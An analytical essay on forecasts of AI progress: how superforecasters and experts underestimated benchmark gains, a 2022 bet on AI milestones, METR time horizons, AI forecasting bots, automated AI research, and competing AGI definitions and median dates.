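Forecasters with better track records than the average researcher also underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts debated their predictions in teams. According to Hadshar, they stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Four of the questions concerned AI tests whose results are now known. MATH is a collection of competition problems for school students, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

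| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closely connected, since a better language model tends to do better on every test. It is therefore fairer to count the forecasters' errors as one large mistake about how fast language models would improve than as four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

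The experts' mistake on MATH and MMLU may have been ordinary. About a quarter of results should fall in the top quarter of a forecaster's predicted distribution. If the percentages show the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, both results were near the edge of the experts' top quarter. The superforecasters' 7% and 9% are harder to excuse, and neither group did well on the Olympiad.

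Across all 38 resolved questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to energy, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so this failure does not show that superforecasters were generally worse. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. This second finding may be the more useful one for AI, where many people seem to have expected the trend to slow down.

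### Forecasts that came true within weeks

The institute's LEAP panel has made the same kind of error over much shorter periods. In November and December 2025, the institute asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

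That result is less decisive than it sounds because it rests on few problems. The test's organisers change the problems, and the 33% came from the set for the third quarter of 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The four leading models had previously solved one problem each, and three different problems between them.

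The institute will also count the best score on any set, even if later sets prove harder, so one unusually easy set could settle the question. The experts still forecast too low, since 14% is only about two problems out of 15, but one quarter's result can't show that they were wrong by five years.

LEAP's forecast for longer software tasks came into doubt even sooner. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model completes at a given success rate. In April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. LEAP asked what the longest would be by the end of the year, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

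On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, the Forecasting Research Institute reported. That exceeded the public's median forecast for December and came within about 10% of the experts' median of 3.4 hours, with more than seven months left. The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months from 1.5 hours. It doubled in under three weeks, though only because Anthropic had already built the model when the experts were answering.

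METR's measurements also become less reliable for the best models. In May, METR warned that its tasks were too short to measure 50% horizons above 16 hours, which was already roughly Mythos Preview's horizon. The 80% figure is probably more reliable because it involves shorter tasks, but a forecast of this year's horizon still depends partly on whether METR can find harder tasks.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with people at the institute, gives two explanations for why good forecasters seem to keep making this mistake. One is that they were wrong only once, about the period from 2022 to 2026, and the error shows up in every question because all AI abilities rise together. The other is that their usual method suits AI badly. Superforecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened before and adjust a little for the case at hand.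 In AI, people using this method have done worse than people with one big theory, that larger models trained with more computing power keep getting better.

If the forecasters' method is at fault, their present dates are probably too late as well, whereas a single unlucky error would be no reason to move those dates earlier. The LEAP results favour the view that the method is at fault, because the panel knew in late 2025 how badly the 2022 forecasts had done and its own forecasts were still too low. In summer 2026, forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this as another failure, presumably because of OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

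### A bet on mathematics and clean dishes

In 2022 two sceptics put money on several of these tests at once. Somebody had written on the forum LessWrong that there was a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded with a list of seven events and bet that no more than one would happen:

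- A model scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU.
- A company uses more than 10³⁰ calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion, to train one model.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first try.
- An AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot washes dishes, takes them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, with an error rate below 1% and in less than 120% of the time a person takes.
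- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the position at the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger took the bet for 2030 and put up $1,500 against the sceptics' $500. At those odds, Barnett and Besiroglu would break even if they won a quarter of the time:

0.25 × $1,500 − 0.75 × $500 = $0

Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet but thought it was worth making at those odds. Several readers objected that the odds hardly contradicted the post he was answering. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance might easily give two of these milestones a 70% chance, and so might the person betting against the milestones.

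Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded in December. Both conceded before two events had happened. But AI had met the two mathematical conditions by the 2026 deadline, so the concessions look right.

Barnett then went through the list and concluded that most of it had been much too easy. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a very hard test. When he finally read the problems, he judged that about 80% needed only routine calculation. The previous best score of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already out of date, so it was weak evidence that MATH was hard. The APPS test accepted some incorrect programs. Computing power was doubling every six months, and another three and a half years of that trend would have been enough to reach the $1 billion mark.

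He still defended only the prediction about the dishes. He has been right so far, since Figure's humanoid can load a dishwasher but can't handle cutlery. Tesla's result is hard to judge, because the bet counts mistakes that a human driver prevented, while the company publishes statistics on collisions.

The original post had already explained why AI might progress at different rates in mathematics and housework. It argued that driving and handling objects required an extremely good model of the physical world and involved control problems that had little to do with reasoning in symbols. An AI could therefore become very good at writing software while self-driving cars still didn't work. The post's author later retracted it as unconstructive, but this argument has held up well.

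### Do physical tasks always come late?

The survey and the bet suggest that digital milestones arrive earlier than forecast and physical ones later. The 2022 tournament gives some support from outside robotics, because the same people who underestimated AI overestimated two energy technologies. For example, they expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Equipment takes time to build, and a better language model does little to speed that up.

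But the rule has exceptions. The running robot came early even though running is a physical task, and the Angry Birds milestone came late even though it's a computer game. Three physical milestones are also too few to establish much of a pattern.

A better predictor may be whether an AI can practise the task easily and find out immediately whether it has succeeded. A poker program can play itself millions of times, with a clear result each time, and a computer can check a formal proof. Running also meets this test, because a simulated robot can fall repeatedly as it learns. Laundry and LEGO do not, because handling objects is still hard to practise in simulation.

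Telephone banking also fits the pattern. It is entirely digital, but a bot can't easily practise on thousands of real customers, and there is no quick way to tell whether a customer was satisfied. Angry Birds is an exception, since a program can practise it at no cost. The most likely explanation is that few people tried very hard, because it offered much less money and prestige than Go or StarCraft.

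On this view, forecasters should expect progress on robot hands to remain slow while legs improve quickly, and they shouldn't assume that AI will master a job early just because people do it on a screen. But this explanation was easier to find once the results were known, so it deserves less confidence than if someone had used it to predict them.

### Why a high score may not mean human-level work

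Some benchmark scores look higher than they are because a model can guess. MMLU has four options per question, so random answers score 25%. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score s will be:

s = k + (1 − k) / 4

A model that scores 80% then knows about 73% of the answers. One reader of the bet noted that ordinary people score about 35%, which means they know 13% of the answers, while specialists score about 90% and know 87%. A score of 80% is therefore far above what ordinary people get but below what specialists get, and "reached human level" in a headline could refer to either group.

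Tests also have to be practical to mark, so their questions tend to be short and self-contained, with known answers. Much professional work has none of these features. An accountant may have to find out what the client needs, notice that a document is missing and remember what was agreed in March. A model can do very well on accountancy exams without having done any of these things.

METR's time horizons come closer to real work because its tasks can take hours, but an 80% success rate isn't what employers expect from staff. If a project consists of five such tasks, each depends on the one before, and nobody checks the results, the model finishes the project correctly about a third of the time:

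0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

A person who checks each stage could raise that a good deal, but then the system is no longer doing the work alone.

Soon after he offered the bet, Barnett made the related argument that there was still a huge gap between good test scores and an AI that reshapes the economy. AI had been doing well on tests since 2012, he said, and each time researchers invented a harder one that came a little closer to what people mean by intelligence. One of his critics pointed to the trend itself, arguing that if neural networks could win Olympiad gold only 14 years after they became good at recognising images, they were unlikely to need many more years to do most other things. A single score is a poor measure of a system's usefulness, but AI's long record of passing harder tests is still evidence that it will pass the remaining ones.

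### Can AI forecast as well as the forecasters?

Forecasting is itself a narrow task, and researchers have tried to predict when AI would match human performance at it. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of predictions about real events. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better).

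The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. At that rate, closing GPT-4.5's gap of 0.020 would take 1.25 years from its release in February 2025, or until about May 2026. Bastani and colleagues extended a line through the scores of successive leading models and got November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The two dates differ by six months only because the lines start at different points.

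People's own forecasts were later. In a survey published in February 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on this test. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

By July 2026 AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them. That was four months before the extrapolated date and well within its range. The result may not settle the LEAP question, which was about beating superforecasters, since the institute says the data fit a tie better than a win. But the straight-line extrapolation was much more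 accurate than the panel, as simple trends had been in 2022.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that this was a fair contest. Its paper *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, in which people worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, while the AI systems answered newer questions. Teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better than individuals. The company has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the main problem, that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

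A more serious objection is that the models may be copying the market. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and in the main ranking the models are given the current market forecast. Bastani and colleagues themselves found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts. Dominus (2026) checked how many of the 527 entrants had beaten the market forecasts they were given, as of August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the market, and none reliably did better.

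If all 527 forecasters were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would still appear to beat it by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Dominus allowed for that, and Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to reliably beating the market. The copying problem weakens the claim that AI has independent judgement, but the superforecasters didn't clearly beat the market on these questions either.

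Metaculus runs contests in which people and bots answer the same questions, so the comparison doesn't rely on old human scores. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its ordinary users by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The table shows how a team of bots scored against a team of professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals were ahead.

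| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

These figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). By mid-2026 the bots had nearly matched the professionals, whose remaining lead was too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier, the trend had suggested that the bots were getting worse. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. The bots' team also scored much better because it contained only the ten best bots, whereas a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

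Bots have done better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everybody. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who writes Telling the Future, regards such wins as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. He used to think AI was far from human level but now thinks it is close, mainly because a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He also works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots. For one question, its bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

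On short questions with clear answers, AI is about as good as the best people, and the date that Bastani and colleagues extrapolated was, if anything, slightly late. There is less evidence that AI does as well on other kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier the models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Nobody has had time to test them on forecasts decades ahead. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have.

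## Which narrow tasks are expected to reach human level between 2027 and 2035?

Forecasters expect AI to match skilled people in software first, perhaps as early as 2028, and some expect it to match them in AI research within months of that. They are less sure about the hardest problems in mathematics. They expect driverless cars to provide about a fifth of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. The table gives median forecasts from the LEAP panel.

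| Field | Event | Starting point | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 80% success on tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes (May 2026) | 2030 | Superforecasters 2028, public 2037 |
| Mathematics | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helps to | One of the seven solved, without AI | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Superforecasters 21% by 2030 |
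| Driving | Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% (late 2024) | 7.3% in 2027, 20% in 2030 | Public 12% in 2030 |

Only the software event compares AI with an ordinary professional. Most mathematicians will never solve a problem as hard as those on the Millennium list, and the ride-hailing figure depends on both how well the cars drive and how many of them companies put on the road.

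### A day's work in software

The software forecast uses METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work unattended for eight hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, makes the same distinction.

LEAP's experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Their forecast for that year implied a doubling about every seven months, but they then expected a rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours by the end of 2030, which implies a doubling every 39 months. The superforecasters' answers imply a doubling every 20 months after 2026. A shortage of money, chips or data could cause a slowdown of that size, but there was no sign of a slowdown in May 2026, when Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours.

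If D is the doubling time in months, the wait from 3.1 hours to a horizon of h hours is:

D × log₂(h / 3.1)

The table applies this from May 2026, with three doubling times chosen for illustration.

| Horizon at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday (8 hours) | Oct 2026 | Feb 2027 | Sep 2027 |
| Workweek (40 hours) | Aug 2027 | Jul 2028 | Jan 2030 |
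| Workmonth (167 hours) | Apr 2028 | Sep 2029 | Feb 2032 |
| Workyear (2,000 hours) | Jun 2029 | Oct 2031 | Sep 2035 |

Even in the slowest column, models can complete workday-long tasks before 2028, so the panel's dates look late. The dates for longer tasks are much less certain, because any error in the doubling time adds up with each doubling. *The Customer Is the Builder* extends a line through METR's data to the same four task lengths and calls the result an extrapolation, not a forecast. Its error bands come from refitting the line to 10,000 random resamples of the models, so they leave out any error from METR's choice of tasks, which may be the larger source of error.

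METR may struggle to confirm an eight-hour horizon at 80% success even if a model has one. Mythos Preview's horizon at 50% success was about five times its horizon at 80%. If that ratio holds, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 80% would have one of about 41 hours at 50%, well beyond METR's 16-hour limit. METR estimates both figures from the same fitted curve, so it would need many longer tasks, and skilled people would have to spend days on each to establish how long it takes. Some of the panel may have chosen later dates for this reason, though it is hard to explain the public's 2037 date that way.

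The public's answers also seem hard to reconcile with another of its forecasts. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of at least $10 billion. The public's median was the end of 2031, compared with 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters. So the public expected tiny companies to reach that valuation six years before AI could reliably do a day's programming. An investment bubble could explain that order, but more likely people answered the two questions without connecting them.

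Experts disagree less about the dates for hiring. The median expert expected people with at most a year of experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panellists blamed AI for the drop, and others blamed the wider economy.

### Can AI do AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI gave no probability, and a company can aim for a date it doesn't expect to meet. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in May 2026 put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. If he meant the end of 2027, his median date falls around the end of August 2028.

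Clark also co-wrote a more cautious paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It reports that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long AI research projects at mid-2028. It takes full automation within a few years seriously but doesn't give it a probability.

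The pace of progress needed to meet that date depends on the success rate required. Starting from Mythos Preview's results, the horizon would have to double every seven or eight months to reach one workmonth at 50% success by mid-2028, or every four and a half months to reach it at 80%. "Months-long" suggests more than one month, and reaching three months of work at 80% would require a doubling every three and a half months.

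AI research is easier to automate than most jobs because nearly all of it happens on computers, many results can be measured clearly, and AI companies have detailed records of their own work. Chan and colleagues note that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By Anthropic's own count, AI was completing 26% of its research and development work by August with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference.

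Results are worse when an agent has to supply the scientific ideas too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises a six-day study in which researchers gave an agent the same starting point as two human teams preparing conference papers on open problems. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had a computing budget but no scientific help. It did a lot of engineering, but neither of its papers made substantive progress and experts rejected both. The researchers repeated the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures.

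Two papers are a small sample, but older tests point the same way:

- Agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts on AI research tasks with short time limits and lost to them with long ones.
- In early 2025, the best agent scored 27% on a set of machine-learning papers that it had to replicate from scratch. People scored 41%.
- Reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than those of researchers. Once experts had carried out both sets of ideas, that advantage disappeared and the human projects scored higher.

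The last result may matter most for the 2028 dates. A company can check within minutes whether code runs, but it may take months to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing, so a model gets far less practice at choosing ideas. Newer models may have improved at choosing ideas, but GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, so it has yet to match them even at well-defined work.

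If AI takes over AI research, forecasts for every other field may need to move earlier. Better models would provide more and faster automated researchers, which could build still better models. But each further improvement tends to take more work than the last. Chan and colleagues describe the balance between these two effects with a number r, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if r is below 1, stays steady at 1 and accelerates above it. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster within about a year and a half.

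Training time and limited computing power might well prevent this acceleration. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so a company couldn't train a new model from scratch every five weeks. It could keep improving an existing one, but nobody knows by how much. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce this acceleration if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The estimates of r are therefore a reason to take early dates seriously, but not to predict a particular year.

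Other researchers are divided. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It asked about self-improvement, in which an AI helps to create a better version of itself and can then continue with little human help. About 26% said this was already possible, 21% expected it within two years, 35% in three to 25 years, and 3% never. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "helps", since AI already writes much of the code for its successors. Clark's condition of no human involvement is much harder to meet.

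### Mathematical proofs and the Millennium Prize

AI is already competitive with professional mathematicians on ordinary research problems. First Proof, an independent project, tested several AI systems on ten new problems. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports that, for seven of them, at least one system produced a solution that graders judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. A mathematician relying on one system could expect fewer than seven successes, because that count takes the best answer from any system.

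LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems sets a much higher standard. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each problem, must recognise the solution. If people solved the problem with AI's help, five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without it.

One way to judge the experts' 20% by 2030 is to start from how often people solve these problems. The institute announced seven in 2000, and mathematicians solved one in the next 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution in five years is:

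1 − e^(−5/25) ≈ 18%

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, thinks that rate is too high, because the problems are much older than the prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he puts their average age at roughly 100 years. Seven problems have then been open for about 700 years in total and produced one solution. With six left, the chance over five years is:

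1 − e^(−6 × 5/700) ≈ 4%

The 18% and 4% figures both exclude any help from AI, so the experts' 20% implies little acceleration from AI if the baseline is 18%, but a lot if it is 4%.

Mayland himself gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The biggest influence on his forecast was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. He had to decide how far to trust this, since Hassabis had an obvious interest in sounding confident. Mayland suspects the other panellists gave the statement less weight or had never seen it.

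His 2% for 2027 reflects the Clay Institute's prize rules, which require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A solution published after 2025 can't meet those conditions by the end of 2027.

The same rules could keep OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, from counting by 2030. The company announced the AI-generated solution in September 2026, after LEAP's experts had answered. It features in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of young mathematicians by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026). If the proof is correct and a journal publishes it in 2027, the two-year wait will end in 2029, leaving the institute about a year to act. The institute took seven years after publication to recognise the only solution so far, a proof of the Poincaré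 conjecture. A similar delay would push recognition to 2034, and a "no" in 2030 would then be weak evidence of what AI could do in 2026.

Recent claims also need checking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a Retraction Watch report from October that OpenAI had withdrawn some preprints from its release of 722 mathematical manuscripts. It also lists a Scientific American report from November that a mathematician at Anthropic claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. AI can now produce proofs faster than specialists can read them, so checking may become the slowest step unless a computer can verify the whole argument.

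In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy predicted, half-jokingly, that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. His audience pointed out that he had only two data points. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) now calls his estimate conservative. That seems fair for problems already stated precisely, but there is less evidence about whether computers can decide which theorems are worth proving.

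### Why drug discovery will take longer to judge

AI could match chemists at designing drug molecules years before anyone knows whether the molecules work. Chan and colleagues expect biology to rely more on real-world experiments than mathematics or coding does, and these experiments give slower, noisier and more expensive feedback.

If safety tests, trials in patients and approval take seven years, a drug that an AI designs in 2028 would go on sale in 2035, and one designed in 2030 would miss the period. Forecasts of approved drugs by 2035 are therefore mostly about molecules that chemists and AI will design in the next two years. Better models could help by choosing molecules that are less likely to fail, but they can't shorten a five-year study of side effects to six months.

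### From 0.27% to 17% of rides

LEAP's driving question counts trips in cars that drive themselves, at least within a set area, without a person ready to take over. The engineering body SAE calls this Level 4. The starting figure of 0.27%, for the last quarter of 2024, includes only Waymo, but Mayland also had to consider Tesla, Uber, Lyft and any later entrants.

He looked at how earlier technologies had spread. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and he judged that driverless cars were just entering the steep part. Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis suggested that the share was doubling every year. Three doublings take it to 2027 and six to 2030:

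0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2%

0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3%

The median expert's forecast for 2030 is less than three points higher, but it assumes much faster growth up to 2027. The share would have to triple every year to reach 7.3% in 2027, then grow by only about 40% a year to reach 20% in 2030. Mayland thinks the experts underrated the need to build cars and win approval city by city. He compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. The 2027 figure will be a good test of the two views because one forecast for that year is more than three times the other.

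Small changes in the growth rate have a large effect on Mayland's 2030 figure:

| Growth from late 2024 | Share in late 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold every year | 9% |
| 2-fold, with one year of no growth | 9% |
| 2-fold every year | 17% |
| 2.2-fold every year | 31% |

A serious accident followed by a regulatory crackdown could stop growth for a year. But growth could also be faster, as Mayland worries that Tesla might make large numbers of existing cars driverless through a software update, which would avoid the wait for new vehicles. If the question covers all of 2030 rather than just the last quarter, steady doubling gives only about 14%.

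If the share kept doubling each year after 2030, it would reach 35% in 2031, 69% in 2032 and more than 100% in 2033, so growth has to slow before then. Even so, the calculation shows how a technology with less than 1% of the market in 2024 could provide most rides in the early 2030s. Rodney Brooks would still object if remote staff had to rescue the cars, and LEAP's question doesn't cover how often that happens.

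### What researchers expect for other tasks

The broadest task forecasts come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. They gave AI at least an even chance of reaching several milestones by 2028:

- building a payment-processing website from scratch without help
- writing a song that people can't distinguish from a new one by a popular musician
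- downloading a large language model and fine-tuning it without help

The website and the fine-tuning look well within reach before 2028. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems already complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, and fine-tuning a model can be a task of that size. The payment site is harder to judge, because a site that works in a demonstration may still have a security flaw that lets someone steal money. Whether the song passes depends on who is listening, since a casual listener may miss differences that a devoted fan would notice.

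AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies (10%), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts then excluded people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. They can see unreleased models, so their absence may make the forecasts for digital tasks too late.

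The delay before publication has probably left the December 2024 forecasts more out of date for software than for most other fields, including manual work. When the researchers answered, AI was writing a few per cent of the approved code at Anthropic, but by publication it was writing over 80%. Robots also improved over that period, but they still can't do most household chores reliably.

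## When do forecasters expect the first AGI systems?

Published median dates for AGI run from 2027 to 2116, largely because forecasters define the term differently. In October 2026, Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" system in September 2027 and a stronger one, which must pass a robotics test, in November 2030. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals at desk work by 2050, if it does so this century. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave median dates of 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every job.

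### What a system has to do to count

The table compares six definitions. One comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress.

| Term | What the system has to do | Robot needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a text-only Turing test, match the top quarter of SAT takers at mathematics, solve common-sense language puzzles and explore an old Atari game after less than 100 hours of play | No |
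| First general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a longer Turing test, average 90% on MMLU, solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS and assemble a complicated model car | Yes |
| AGI (LEAP) | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
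| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | Yes |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |

The Metaculus question about the first general AI, written by the user Anthony (2020), includes a robotics test that is narrower than it sounds. A robot could build the required model car and still be unable to wash a dish. The conversation test looks harder. According to Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the test lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and has judges who try to expose the machine.

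AI Impacts' definition of HLMI doesn't mention robots, but "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. Respondents may leave out jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could exist before it replaces any workers.

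LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require a robot, yet its median date is about twenty years later than the one for Metaculus's robot-building system. The word "every" in LEAP's definition probably explains much of the gap. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but not psychotherapists wouldn't count as AGI. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute measures AI against people's performance in 2025, so professionals who improve by using AI don't raise the standard. A footnote in its announcement describes a different event, in which AI beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. This standard requires more skill but allows some exceptions.

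### The dates side by side

The last two columns again come from drawing straight lines between published dates, with a limit where the year falls outside them.

| Event | Source and date | Median | Other dates given | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, Oct 2026 | Sep 2027 | Quartiles Sep 2026 and Nov 2029 | Over 75% | Over 75% |
| First general AI | Metaculus, Oct 2025 | Jun 2033 | Quartiles Oct 2028 and Jun 2045 | 37% | 55% |
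| First general AI | Metaculus, Oct 2026 | Nov 2030 | Quartiles Mar 2028 and Oct 2036 | 51% | 72% |
| AGI, experts | LEAP, Apr–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Quartiles 2039 and 2065, if before 2100 | Under 20% | Under 20% |
| AGI, superforecasters | LEAP, Apr–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | None | Under 40% | Under 40% |
| HLMI | AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 10% by 2027 | 16% | 26% |
| HLMI | AI Impacts, Dec 2024 | 2042 | None | Under 50% | Under 50% |
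| Full automation of labour | AI Impacts, 2023 | 2116 | 10% by 2037 | Under 10% | Under 10% |

The 16% and 26% estimates for HLMI are the least reliable of these, because they come from a line drawn between two data points twenty years apart.

LEAP's experts gave their dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The probability of AGI by 2039 is therefore:

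0.8 × 25% = 20%

The unconditional probability of AGI is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% about halfway between those dates, around 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). A headline that says "experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore about seven years too early. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies two medians, which may reflect different experts' answers.

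The panel also forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will be a technology of the millennium, comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that its effect will be on the scale of the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the 20% for AGI by 2039. Some of the gap arises because the 35% is based on averages and the 20% is a median. But experts may also think that AI could change society as much as farming did without outperforming people in some office jobs.

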